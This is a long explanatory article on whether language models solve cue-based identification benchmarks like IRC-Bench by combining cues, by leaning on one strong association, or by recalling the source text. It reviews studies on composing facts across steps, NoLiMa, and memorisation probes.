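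The same thing happens by accident in real data. Feng and colleagues trained a model on SNLI, another test of this kind, using only the second sentence of each pair, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised accuracy to 74.6%, so one apparently useless word was enough to solve 15% of the items that had looked hard. For example, given only the word "camera" from the first sentence, the model now correctly judged that "The young boy is crying" contradicted that sentence, because children near cameras are usually smiling in the training data.

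Something similar could happen in IRC-Bench. One worked example in the prompt describes a narrator who went to boot camp in San Diego and, in the next sentence, to the Pacific as an aircraft mechanic. The expected answer is the United States Marine Corps, but the Navy also trained recruits in San Diego and sent aircraft mechanics to the Pacific. A model that answers "Marine Corps" has used cues from two sentences, so the item counts as non-local. But the cues fit both services, so the answer depends on which name is more common in such stories.

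Benchmark-makers still rely on partial-input tests to rule out shortcuts. *LongSocialBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand long online discussions, includes runs with reduced input, with shuffled comments and without the answer options. It concludes that nobody can solve the benchmark from the options, the question wording or the topic. That may well be true, but by Feng and colleagues' argument, such tests rule out only the shortcuts the benchmark-makers thought to try.

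A success on partial input is more informative than a failure, although it too has more than one explanation. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new inference items from recent Wikipedia text, so that none of the models they tested could have seen them. Two other language models wrote sentences for most of the items. With the nouns removed, eight models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance performance on items in the style of MNLI, and 37% to 57% on items written to avoid MNLI's known giveaways, such as "not" in contradictions. So part of the remaining performance came from habits of wording. But when the researchers removed the evidence passages entirely from yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical test, models kept 64% to 89%. The researchers found no giveaways in those questions and think the models knew the biology.

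IRC-Bench permits a model to use knowledge in this way, such as by naming Rosa Parks from the bus seat. A giveaway in an item also doesn't show that a model can't reason. With the full text, every model scored between 93% and 98% on the new items without the known giveaways.

### Scores on IRC-Bench

Aperstein and colleagues tested three language models on 4,633 passages: OpenAI's GPT-4o (released in May 2024) and GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025), and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024), a small model that anyone can download. All three are old by late-2026 standards, and there seem to be no published IRC-Bench scores for newer models.

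The strictest measure, exact match, requires the answer to match the target's official name, ignoring capitalization. Three looser measures also accept, in turn, an alias from Wikidata, an answer that contains the name or is contained in it, and an answer that shares with the name at least half of their combined words. "Pearl Harbor" fails the exact match for "Attack on Pearl Harbor" but passes the containment measure.

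| System | Exact match (%) | Loosest match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.92 | 20.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five worked examples | 17.83 | 25.66 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.71 | 35.94 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, five worked examples | 28.66 | 39.48 |
| GPT-4o | 27.02 | 35.05 |
| GPT-4o, five worked examples | 31.62 | 41.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 38.94 | 51.59 |

Exact match is too strict for some answers, while the loosest match can accept wrong ones. For example, it would accept "University of California, Los Angeles" for "University of California, Berkeley" because the names share three of their six distinct words. Aperstein and colleagues prefer the alias measure, but its scores look unreliable for three of these systems. For both GPT-4o rows and for GPT-4.1-mini with examples, the alias and containment scores are identical, whereas for every other system the containment score is about 4 to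 8 points higher. Someone probably copied the containment figures into the alias column.

Scores also vary with the type of target. With worked examples, GPT-4o identified 50% of events, 45% of organisations and 44% of places, but only 24% of people. Many of the people are obscure. (The paper labels these figures as alias scores, but they average out to GPT-4o's loosest-match score.)

Without the worked examples, two of which are about Pearl Harbor, the score on events was 34.4%. Including them added about 43 correct answers across the 273 event passages but hardly changed the score on people. If Pearl Harbor is also a test target, the prompt gives away the answer to every passage about it. The published lists of targets would show whether it is one.

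Some wrong answers don't come from a failure to combine cues. Using worked examples, GPT-4.1-mini classified 200 of GPT-4o's errors and judged that 27.5% gave the wrong type of thing. In the telehealth passage, the narrator describes remote care during "the viral outbreak", and GPT-4o answered "COVID-19 pandemic". It correctly identified something the passage describes without naming, but this was not the test-maker's target, and the prompt doesn't specify which type to look for. In a passage about a write-up of a historic estate by "a famous 19th-century author", GPT-4o named an estate, Monticello, when the target was the author, Harriet Beecher Stowe.

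Other errors look more like the models used only some of the cues. The three models' wrong answers include "Okinawa" for Iwo Jima and "Jack Johnson" for Lou Ambers, another boxer. When GPT-4o was given worked examples, its most common error, at 42%, was a name of the right type with no close connection to the target.

### Choosing from a list

Aperstein and colleagues also tested retrieval systems, which rank a list of 12,337 possible targets instead of producing a name. These systems convert the passage and each target into lists of numbers, then rank the targets by how similar their numbers are to the passage's. The best one used a short description of each target. It ranked the right target first for 16.6% of passages before training on IRC-Bench. After training, it ranked the right target first for 35.4% and in the top ten for 71.5%.

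These scores aren't directly comparable with the language models' scores, because the answer is always on the list, but they are still relevant to non-locality. Aperstein and colleagues argue that non-locality puts such systems at a structural disadvantage, since each one compresses a whole passage into a single vector and may lose the separate cues. But the trained system, with 110 million parameters, came close to the best language model, which has about 8 billion. Either it keeps more of the separate cues than the researchers expected, or many passages don't require them.

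GPT-4.1-mini scored lower on exact match when given a shortlist of five candidates (19.7%) than when it answered without one (25.7%). The candidates came from an untrained retrieval system, and the model could pick one or suggest another. The right target was on the shortlist only about a third of the time, and Aperstein and colleagues think that wrong candidates sometimes led the model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right.

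### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Scores fell for all three models when Aperstein and colleagues prompted them to list the cues, decide what type of thing the cues suggest, and then find a name that fits all of them. If the task is to combine cues, one would expect writing them down first to help. The researchers conclude that recognising a target depends on seeing all the cues at once, that models reasoning in steps fixate on one cue at a time, and that designers should switch step-by-step reasoning off.

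However, the first runs were flawed because the step-by-step prompts ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the direct ones at 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each word, and at 0 it always chooses the most likely one. Aperstein and colleagues repeated the runs at 0 for the two OpenAI models. Each cell below gives the exact match, then the loosest match, in per cent.

| Model | Direct answer | Steps, temperature 0.7 | Steps, temperature 0 |
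|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.02 / 35.05 | 22.51 / 32.33 | 25.57 / 38.92 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25.71 / 35.94 | 18.93 / 27.69 | 19.44 / 28.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.92 / 20.18 | 6.22 / 12.24 | not run |

For GPT-4.1-mini the loss is real. For GPT-4o at temperature 0, step-by-step reasoning lowered the exact-match score by 1.5 points and raised the loosest-match score by 3.9. Aperstein and colleagues call this parity, but they compare alias scores, and GPT-4o's direct alias score is one of the doubtful ones. It seems more likely that, when reasoning in steps, GPT-4o found more of the targets but wrote fewer of them in the official form.

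Research on newer models is also evidence against switching reasoning off. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the point where the fact appears and let it continue. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them when answering ordinary questions without reasoning first.

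Recall was worst for rare facts and for what Calderon and colleagues call reverse questions, in which the answer is the thing the source text mentions first. A model that has stored the fact that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club may still fail when asked which band played its first show there. Most questions in identification tests run in this direction, from the facts to the name. GPT-5 answered 83% of direct questions about facts it had stored and 74% of reverse ones. Reasoning before answering added 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which nearly closed the gap.

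Recalling these facts requires no chain of deductions, so it is not obvious why reasoning helps. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes that the extra words give the model room for further computation, whatever the words are, and that writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to retrieve. Listing the cues in an IRC-Bench passage might help in the same way. But asking a model to think step by step may add little if it already reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this instruction improved the open model GPT-OSS-20B's recall by only 1.1 and 1.3 points on two sets of trivia questions.

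None of these studies used scattered cues, so they don't refute Aperstein and colleagues' explanation. But the advice to switch reasoning off is based on two small models and a result for GPT-4o that reverses on the looser measures.

### What fine-tuning taught the model

The smallest language model in the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, scored highest after fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task. Aperstein and colleagues fine-tuned it on 17,971 passages with their answers, for less than $20, and its exact match rose from 13.92% to 38.94%. It can't have memorised the test answers from those passages, because the data were split by target.

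They attribute the gain to three transferable skills: giving one name in its official form, knowing which combinations of time, place and relationship help identify the name, and knowing what types of answer to expect. Only the second is contextual inference. The other two are answer habits that help on IRC-Bench but perhaps nowhere else.

Learning the form of the answer probably explains little of the fine-tuned model's advantage. The five worked examples also show a model what an answer should look like, and they raised Llama's score by only 3.9 points. If the fine-tuned model had merely learned to write names correctly, its advantage should also shrink on the loosest measure, which allows small differences in form, but it grows from 25 points to 31.

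Learning which type of answer to give could explain more of the gain from fine-tuning. Places make up 47.3% of the passages, and a passage often leaves several things unnamed, so a model can improve by learning that the place is usually the one to name. The untuned Llama got roughly four in five passages wrong on the loosest measure, and about 31% of its errors were answers of the wrong type, which is about a quarter of the test. Correcting all of them would account for about 25 points of the 31-point gain. The true contribution must be much smaller, because learning that the answer is a town doesn't identify which town.

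Fine-tuning may also have made it easier for Llama to produce names it had already memorised. Xia and colleagues found that this same model recognises many words it can't produce, and *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* reports that training can teach reasoning models to recall stored facts more reliably. That would be a real improvement in recall, but it can't explain why the retrieval system's score doubled with training, because that system is given all the names. The retrieval result is therefore better evidence that training on these passages teaches something about matching cues to targets, although a retrieval system can also learn to favour places.

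Two simple comparisons would help to separate these explanations. One is to tell the untuned Llama what type of target to look for and see how much of the gap disappears. The other is to fine-tune a copy on plain questions with the same names as answers, which would train recall without training the combination of cues. The published scores by type don't include the fine-tuned model, so it isn't clear whether fine-tuning helped mainly on places.

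### Is 42% a ceiling?

Aperstein and colleagues suggest that the best systems are already close to the highest score the cues allow. They asked GPT-4o whether it could identify the target in each of 500 test passages from the rewritten text alone. It answered "yes" for 5.8% and "probably" for 36.2%, a total of 42.0%, which is close to the fine-tuned Llama's alias score of 41.4%. Because the two figures come from unrelated models, Aperstein and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that both are about right.

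But GPT-4o gave these ratings together with its leak judgements. In an April 2026 draft, Aperstein and colleagues write that the judge had the target's identity "for reference", so it had to rate each passage as if it didn't have the answer. A Californian university in 1956 and a Nobel Prize seem to point to Kenneth Arrow once one knows he is the answer, but when GPT-4o worked from the passage without the answer, its guess was John Nash. Having the answer would tend to make the ratings too high, though a judge with little information about a target may rate a passage too low because it can't tell how distinctive the cues are.

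The scores suggest that 42% is not a limit. The fine-tuned Llama reaches 51.6% on the loosest measure, and although some of the extra answers are wrong, others are correct names in an unofficial form. For 71.5% of passages, the trained retrieval system narrows 12,337 candidates to ten that include the right one. That does not identify the name, but many passages evidently contain more information than the ratings imply. The 42% figure also depends on where the cut-off is set. GPT-4o judged a further 7.2% of passages "possible with expertise", and current models have considerable expertise. Counting those passages would raise the supposed ceiling to 49.2%.

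Two equal totals can also come from different passages. Aperstein and colleagues published all 500 judgements, so anyone who runs the fine-tuned model on the same passages can check whether it succeeds mainly on those GPT-4o rated recoverable. If it often succeeds where GPT-4o answered "no", either GPT-4o underrated the cues or the model is guessing well. A better estimate of the ceiling would come from people who know the subject, or from a stronger model with search tools, if they had to name the target without seeing it first.

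## Answers triggered by one associated cue

A model that names Rosa Parks when a passage mentions someone refusing to give up a bus seat may not be inferring anything. If enough training documents mention Parks soon after similar words, those words alone will lead the model to produce her name, and it doesn't have to represent how she is related to the event.

A model can answer a two-step question by inference or by jumping from one cue to an associated answer. Suppose it has to name the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born. It can recall that she was born in Poland and then that Poland's capital is Warsaw. But Curie was born in Warsaw itself, so a great many documents mention her and the city together, and the model can go straight from her name to Warsaw without using Poland. Both routes give the right answer here, but they might not if the question were about the footballer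 Pelé. Recalling that he was born in Brazil and that its capital is Brasília gives the right answer, whereas a jump could well give Santos, where he played for most of his career.

Yang and colleagues checked how common the problem was in Compositional Celebrities, a set of two-step questions that other researchers published in 2023. For all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the celebrity and the capital appeared together in at least one document in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Across all question types, the celebrity and the answer appeared together for 85% of questions. The share was lowest, at 21%, for questions about the country's name in Urdu, presumably because few English documents about a celebrity include the Urdu name.

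But one shared document among billions is only weak evidence of a shortcut. The same check flagged all 468 questions about a country's rounded latitude, whose answers are small numbers that appear in documents about almost anyone.

### Two-step questions without the shortcut

Yang and colleagues built a set of questions in 2024 to test whether models can compose facts without this help. They started with about 100,000 chains of two facts from Wikidata and removed every chain whose first item and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names. Developers keep most training data secret, so the researchers searched six public collections instead, with about 4.8 billion different documents. This left about 32,000 chains, which they cut to 7,232 questions by thinning out the most common type.

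They also tried to prevent guessing. They dropped questions in which a name gives away the middle step, as "University of Washington" gives away the United States, and kept ones like Natalie Portman's country of birth, which is Israel. During testing, they repeated each question with the person's name removed ("in the year the person was born"), and did not count the question for any model that still answered correctly. The models also had to reply with the answer alone, because the aim was to measure composition without written reasoning.

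The composition score is the share of two-step questions that a model answers correctly, counting only questions where it knows both single facts. The score depended heavily on what linked the two facts.

| Middle step | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | National anthem of the country where a person was born | 82.6 | 84.5 |
| Year | Winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a person was born | 6.7 | 5.7 |
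| All questions | | 8.4 | 7.6 |

The overall score almost entirely reflects performance on questions with a year as the intermediate answer, which make up 6,975 of the 7,232 questions. Only 166 have a country as the intermediate answer. The filter caused much of this imbalance by removing most of the country questions, because people and facts about their countries often appear in the same document.

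The high score on countries suggests that models can sometimes compose facts. Yang and colleagues found further evidence inside Mistral 7B, a small open model. They took its internal state just after it had read a phrase such as "the country where this person was born", copied that state into an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model then named the country. This worked more often for countries than for years, which suggests that the model had worked out the middle step more often for countries. The researchers don't know why countries are easier, but suspect that training text more often combines facts about them.

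Scores were about three times higher on a comparison set with the same mix of question types but none of the safeguards. The difference can't all be attributed to people and answers appearing together, because the comparison also allowed lucky guesses and answers with written reasoning.

These results are outdated as a measure of what models can do. GPT-4o scored 92.8% on composition when it could write out its steps, and most leading models now reason in writing before they answer. But the experiment still shows how much a benchmark's score can depend on which pairs its makers leave in.

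### Training on people who don't exist

Filtering questions after a model is trained leaves some doubt about what its training data contained. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. Each person had a birthday, a home city, a university and a few other attributes, plus one friend and one enemy. The training data included five versions of every biography. For some of the people, it also included composed facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The other people appeared in no composed facts.

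With the biographies alone, a model answered 97% of single-fact questions about the held-out people correctly but only about 1% of two-step questions. It could name a person's friend, and it could say when that friend was born if the question gave the friend's name, but it could rarely do so if the question said only "the person's friend".

Karmim and colleagues then tried nine mixtures of extra training text. They fine-tuned each model on questions about three-quarters of the people with composed facts and tested it on the other quarter. The best mixture raised two-step accuracy on that quarter to 76%, but accuracy for the held-out people stayed at 1% or 2% with every mixture. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed equally low for everyone, including the people for whom two-step accuracy had risen. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations for particular people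 rather than a general way to compose facts.

Two-step accuracy also depended on whether the composed facts named the friend. It stayed at 2% when they did, but when they didn't, it rose to 54% for ordinary sentences and 71% for a structured record format. The person appeared close to the answer in both cases, so closeness alone did not create a link that the model could use. One likely reason is that a model reading "Zinedine's friend Thierry was born on" can predict the date from Thierry's name, so connecting the date with Zinedine doesn't improve the prediction. If so, counting shared documents, as Yang and colleagues did, overstates how many shortcuts a model has learned.

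The failure on held-out people is compatible with the 80% scores on country questions, because Yang and colleagues removed only questions where the person and that particular answer appeared in the same document. Someone who never appears beside the title of a national anthem may still appear in many other composed statements, such as one that mentions the capital of their country. The held-out people in the 2026 experiment appeared in no such statements.

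Karmim and colleagues used models with at most 774 million parameters, invented text and only two relations between people. They argue that a larger model would fail in the same way, because size can't supply a missing training signal. That is plausible for invented people, but real people appear in long documents with many related facts, and they leave open whether such documents could replace the composed statements. They also note that the failure concerns facts a model has to recall from memory, not facts given in the prompt. An identification test involves both, because the passage contains the cues but the model has to recall how they are linked to the target.

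### NoLiMa: hiding the matching words

In *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), the answer is in the text, but a model has to use an association it remembers to find it. The test adapts the "needle in a haystack" format, in which a model has to find one relevant sentence in a long irrelevant text. Usually the question repeats words from that sentence, so a model can search for them. By one measure of overlap, about 90% of the question's words appear in the relevant sentence in the standard version, compared with 7% in NoLiMa.

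In one item, the sentence states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. In a harder version, the question is who has been to Saxony, the German state that contains Dresden, which Modarressi and colleagues count as two associative steps. Other items rely on common sense, such as knowing that a character who has been vegan for years can't eat fish-based meals.

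The names are random, so no model can have memorised that the answer is Yuki. The researchers built the surrounding text from short extracts of ten books and removed sentences that could suggest another answer. They also avoided ambiguous links, such as a character living in Cambridge, which could be in England or Massachusetts. For each of the 58 pairs of questions and sentences, they placed the sentence at 26 positions in five different texts, which makes 7,540 tests for every text length.

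Nearly all of the 13 models did well on short texts and much worse on long ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 97.3% to 42.7%. Eleven models fell below half their short-text score. The number of steps in a question also mattered. At 32,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored 79.8% on one-step questions, so it must have done considerably worse on two-step ones.

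Modarressi and colleagues then put the matching words back, either by asking directly about what the sentence states or by offering multiple-choice options that include the character's name. Accuracy was high again, even in long texts, so the models had not simply lost track of the sentence. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers inserted an irrelevant sentence that contained matching words, about a newspaper article on Dresden.

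NoLiMa therefore rules out word matching as an explanation for correct answers, but not learned association, which it is designed to require. The Semper Opera House and Dresden appear together in many documents, and the link between them is the same kind that connects a bus seat to Rosa Parks. Even the Saxony question may take only one step if enough documents about the opera house also mention the state. NoLiMa counts steps by how a person would explain the answer, and a model may not take the same steps. The lower scores on two-step questions could mean that the extra step is hard in a long text, or only that Saxony has a weaker association with the opera house than Dresden does.

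### NoLiMa results from 2026

The best models now lose little accuracy in long texts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on NoLiMa's questions about diet, using texts of up to a million characters (roughly 250,000 tokens). In the plain version, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered every one-step question correctly at every length. In the longest texts, GPT-5 got 15 of 16 two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Flash got 13. GLM-5.2, an open model, got only 8 of 16 one-step and 4 of 16 two-step questions right.

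With 16 cases per length, one answer changes a score by about six percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash got 11 of 16 two-step questions right in the shortest texts, so its errors can't all be due to length. One of these questions is which character can't eat brandade, and a model might get it wrong simply because it doesn't link brandade to fish.

Small models still score poorly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On a more conventional question-answering test, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

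Writing out the reasoning helps mainly on questions that have a middle step. When Banerjee and colleagues asked for a short explanation before the answer, average accuracy rose by about 12 points on two-step questions and 2 points on one-step questions. This fits the gap Yang and colleagues found between answers with and without written steps.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested models on text that contradicts learned associations. In one item, the first sentence describes a character as vegan and the second falsely describes falafel as containing minced lamb. The model has to answer from the text alone, so the vegan can't eat falafel. A model that relies on what it has learned about falafel should find no character who can't eat it. Accuracy averaged 69.2%, compared with 76.2% when the second sentence was true. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, while Gemini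 3 Flash's did not fall.

Models could answer these items correctly from a single cue, so a seven-point loss doesn't establish that most correct answers came from reading. A question about who can't eat something suggests a character with a dietary restriction, and the vegan is probably the only one in the text. A model could pick that character without using the claim about lamb. Models also had to cite the lines they had used, and in the contradictory version they gave the right answer and cited both sentences only 44.0% of the time. They may therefore have reached many correct answers without using both sentences, although a missing citation doesn't prove that a model ignored a sentence.

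### Counting how often cue and target occur together

For an identification test, the equivalent check is to measure how often each cue and its target appear together in training text. Test-makers can then report scores separately for strongly and weakly associated cues. Yang and colleagues excluded pairs that appear together, but doing so here would make the benchmark close to unsolvable, because a cue can't help a model find the name if training text never connects the cue with the target, even indirectly.

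A raw count is not a good measure of association, because common cues appear beside many names. It is better to divide by how often the cue appears at all:

strength of a cue = documents with both cue and target ÷ documents with the cue

Suppose 1,000 documents mention someone refusing to give up a bus seat, and 900 of those name Rosa Parks. The strength of that cue is 90%. If 200,000 documents mention Montgomery and 10,000 of those name her, the strength of "Montgomery" is only 5%, even though about eleven times as many documents contain both the cue and her name.

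The test-maker can then group passages by the strength of their strongest cue and report accuracy for each group. If a model identifies most targets in the group with the strongest cues and almost none in the group with the weakest, its score mainly reflects single associations. Success on passages with only weak cues is better evidence that the model combined them, provided there is no leak and the model isn't recalling the source. Unlike the single-sentence test, this check doesn't require cutting up the passage.

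Well-known targets tend to have strongly associated cues, and models have also memorised more about them, so if accuracy rises with cue strength, the cause could be the cues or the additional knowledge. Test-makers should therefore compare passages whose targets appear about equally often in training text. They should also count how often the target appears with pairs of cues. "Senate majority leader" and "president" are each weak cues for Lyndon Johnson, but documents that contain both may name him so often that the pair works like a single strong cue.

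All of this requires training data, which most developers keep secret. Public collections can be used instead, and Yang and colleagues tested how well they work. For the questions with a country in the middle, they also used Google Search to remove pairs that appear together anywhere in an index of about 400 billion documents. Composition scores fell by only about 3% of their previous value, averaged over the five models with enough questions left. So the public collections had not missed enough shared documents to explain the high scores on countries, although this result is only weak evidence about other kinds of question.

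Yang and colleagues needed to show that a pair never appeared together in a model's training data, which nobody can prove from a substitute corpus. Grouping passages by cue strength is easier in this respect, because the substitute only has to put them in roughly the right order. A cue that is strong in billions of public documents is probably strong in undisclosed training data too.

Finding the cues is harder because many cues in a rewritten passage are descriptions, whereas Yang and colleagues searched for names and their aliases. A search for "surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii" will miss most documents about Pearl Harbor, because they use the name or describe the attack in other words. Test-makers would need to search for several wordings of each cue, or use a search tool that matches meaning, and then check a sample of the matches.

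Researchers can test the substitute counts on a model with public training data. OLMo's developers published its training text in the order used in training, so Yang and colleagues could check exactly whether a person and an answer had appeared together. For 110 questions, OLMo 7B could produce both facts at some point in its training and did not seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point, although the person and the answer had never appeared together in any stretch of its training text. For an identification test, a researcher could run OLMo on the same passages and group its scores twice, once by exact counts and once by counts from other public collections. If the two groupings show a similar pattern, the substitute counts are probably good enough for models with secret training data.

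## Recognising a story or puzzle instead of working it out

A model can also get an item right through source recall, by recognising the novel, television script or puzzle that a passage comes from. Measuring how strongly each cue is associated with the answer won't detect this, because a document with only weak cues can still be famous. Researchers instead test for source recall by asking the model for a detail that is hard to supply without remembering the document, or by changing the names and measuring how far the score falls.

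### The name cloze test

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) used a cloze test, or fill-in-the-blank test, to find out which novels ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised, since OpenAI had not disclosed their training data. They chose passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, blanked out the name and asked the model for it. For example, the answer to "Stay gold, ____, stay gold" is Ponyboy. They told the model in the prompt that it had seen the passage in training and must guess even if unsure.

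The researchers hid a name in each of 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction and asked GPT-4 to supply it. The passages contain almost no clues to the name. Always answering "Mary", the most frequent name, would be right 0.6% of the time, and one of the researchers, guessing from the passages alone, got none right. GPT-4 supplied the right name for 98% of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% of those from the first Harry Potter book, but only 2% of those from English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. For novels old enough to be out of copyright, its score correlated closely with the number of copies of their sentences that Google could find on the web.

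A high score doesn't prove that a model remembers the sentence. *OWL* (Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few main characters, such as Alice, account for many of the passages in the 2023 test. A model that recognises only the book can answer "Alice" every time and usually be right. *OWL*'s own test, on 20 novels, balanced how often each character appeared. GPT-4o supplied the missing name for 38.6% of the English passages but identified the book and author for 92.3%. The second task was easier because the passages still contained the character's name. So a model can fail a name cloze item and still recognise the story and draw on what it remembers of the plot.

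### When the context supplies the name

The name cloze test assumes that the passage gives no clues to the missing name, which is less true for stronger models and more informative texts. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to about 200 excerpts from scientific papers. Half of the papers dated from late 2020, so the models had probably seen them in training. The others appeared between November 2024 and April 2025, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers first masked only one name per excerpt, then masked every name. Each cell below gives the percentage of names a model recovered in the older papers, then in the newer ones.

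| Model | One name masked | All names masked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3 / 60.4 | 45.8 / 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 / 50.0 | 39.5 / 31.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0 / 38.5 | 31.0 / 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.8 / 30.2 | 24.2 / 22.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.8 / 38.5 | 19.4 / 15.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7 / 34.4 | 29.4 / 21.5 |

When one name was masked in a paper GPT-4o could not have seen, the model recovered it half the time. A correct answer is therefore very weak evidence that a particular paper was in the training data, and a tester who relied on it would do barely better than chance.

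With every name masked, all six models did better on the older papers, which Janicki and colleagues regard as the strongest evidence of memorisation in their study. But the average gap between older and newer papers hardly changed, from 6.0 points with one name masked to 6.4 with all of them masked. The gap also may not come from remembering the papers, because a paper from 2025 can mention methods and datasets that did not exist when the models were trained, and a model can't supply a name it has never encountered.

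Researchers can combine several probes and check by hand any result that suggests memorisation. *ANIMASK* (2026), which uses stories for simulated role play, describes five probes. The model has to identify a story from its first 300 words, fill in a masked name, continue a passage word for word, predict the ending from the title and set-up, and say what it knows of the story from its title, author and venue. Six models took all five probes, and every result that suggested memorisation turned out to have another cause, such as a name that is easy to guess or a scene header that the script repeats. The researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names.

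### Television scripts with new names

Jiang and Ferraro measured the effect of changing characters' names on how well GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 guess who speaks each line of a television script. They compared three kinds of change. Masking turns Sheldon and Amy, from *The Big Bang Theory*, into P0 and P1. Same-culture replacement turns them into Andrew and Sally, and cross-culture replacement turns them into Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

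To see how well each change hides the source, Jiang and Ferraro gave the models 200 excerpts of about 312 words from 40 television series, films and novels and asked where each came from. The table shows the percentage of excerpts the models identified.

| Names in the excerpt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Masked | 56 | 22 | 48 |
| Same culture | 56 | 52 | 58 |
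| Other culture | 40 | 24 | 32 |

Replacing names with ones from another culture hid the source best for two of the models, while masking names worked slightly better for Llama. Ordinary English names, which earlier researchers had mostly used, left more than half of the excerpts recognisable. Jiang and Ferraro replaced only the main characters' names, so a minor character's name could still reveal the series. One of their printed excerpts, from *The Big Bang Theory*, mentions "Koothrappali and his dog" and a pair of Chewbacca slippers.

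They then replaced the names in six existing tests of character understanding with cross-culture names. Each cell gives the score with the original names, then with the new ones.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess who speaks each line of a television scene | 78.2 / 32.0 | 61.4 / 31.9 | 60.8 / 29.7 |
| Find the mentions of the culprit in *CSI* episodes | 50.1 / 32.9 | 48.3 / 34.7 | 45.1 / 29.8 |
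| Summarise a television episode | 37.5 / 28.7 | 40.1 / 25.9 | 35.6 / 19.3 |
| Link mentions of the same film character | 58.3 / 49.6 | 56.7 / 48.3 | 47.4 / 34.6 |
| Answer questions about scenes from *Friends* | 44.3 / 38.6 | 45.7 / 42.9 | 42.8 / 39.4 |
| Choose a personality trait for a character in a novel | 56.0 / 52.0 | 62.0 / 46.0 | 44.0 / 40.0 |

The most prominent result is GPT-4o's fall of 46.2 points in speaker guessing, which the abstract gives as 45.2% and the introduction as 45.8%. GPT-4o fell much less in the other five tasks, by 17.2 points in one and by between 4 and 9 in the rest.

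Jiang and Ferraro attribute the falls in performance to reliance on verbatim memory. But in speaker guessing, the new names also prevent the model from using knowledge that the researchers consider legitimate. Someone who has watched the series but remembers none of its lines still knows that Sheldon would turn a relationship quiz into a competition. That knowledge is no help when the character is called "Jie Zhang". To compensate, the researchers supplied short character descriptions written by GPT-4, which made little difference. The models may have depended on remembering the lines, or a few sentences of description may convey much less than years of watching the series.

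There is also some doubt about which names the models saw. Jiang and Ferraro write that the replacements kept each character's gender, but the list they print for *Friends* is labelled elsewhere in their work as gender-swapped. Monica becomes Bojing and Ross becomes Meilin, and GPT-4's description of Bojing uses "he". If the models received that list, some cues in the dialogue contradicted the names, and part of the fall would be unrelated to memory.

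### Telling a model to recall or to reason

Jiang and Ferraro also tried to control recall through the prompt, leaving the names unchanged. One prompt told the model to identify the speakers directly from memory, without inferring anything from traits or context. The other told it to analyse relationships, key events and personality, and not to recall who said the lines. The researchers wrote two versions of each prompt, and the table gives average accuracy.

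| Model | Neither instruction | Told to recall | Told to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 77.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.2 | 57.4 | 51.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 56.4 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

The researchers conclude that the models recall by default, since telling them to recall changes little. They also conclude that the reasoning prompt shifts the models towards inference, with a modest downside.

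But the scores don't show whether a model followed its prompt. The recall prompt would also have changed the scores little if the models had ignored it. The reasoning prompt involves matching traits with "known characters", so a model that follows it exactly still uses its memory of the series. The lower scores could mean that the prompt discourages a model from giving an answer it knows. The alternative versions of both prompts also ruled out written steps. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o combined facts far better when it could write out its steps, so a prompt that forbids them is not a good test of reasoning.

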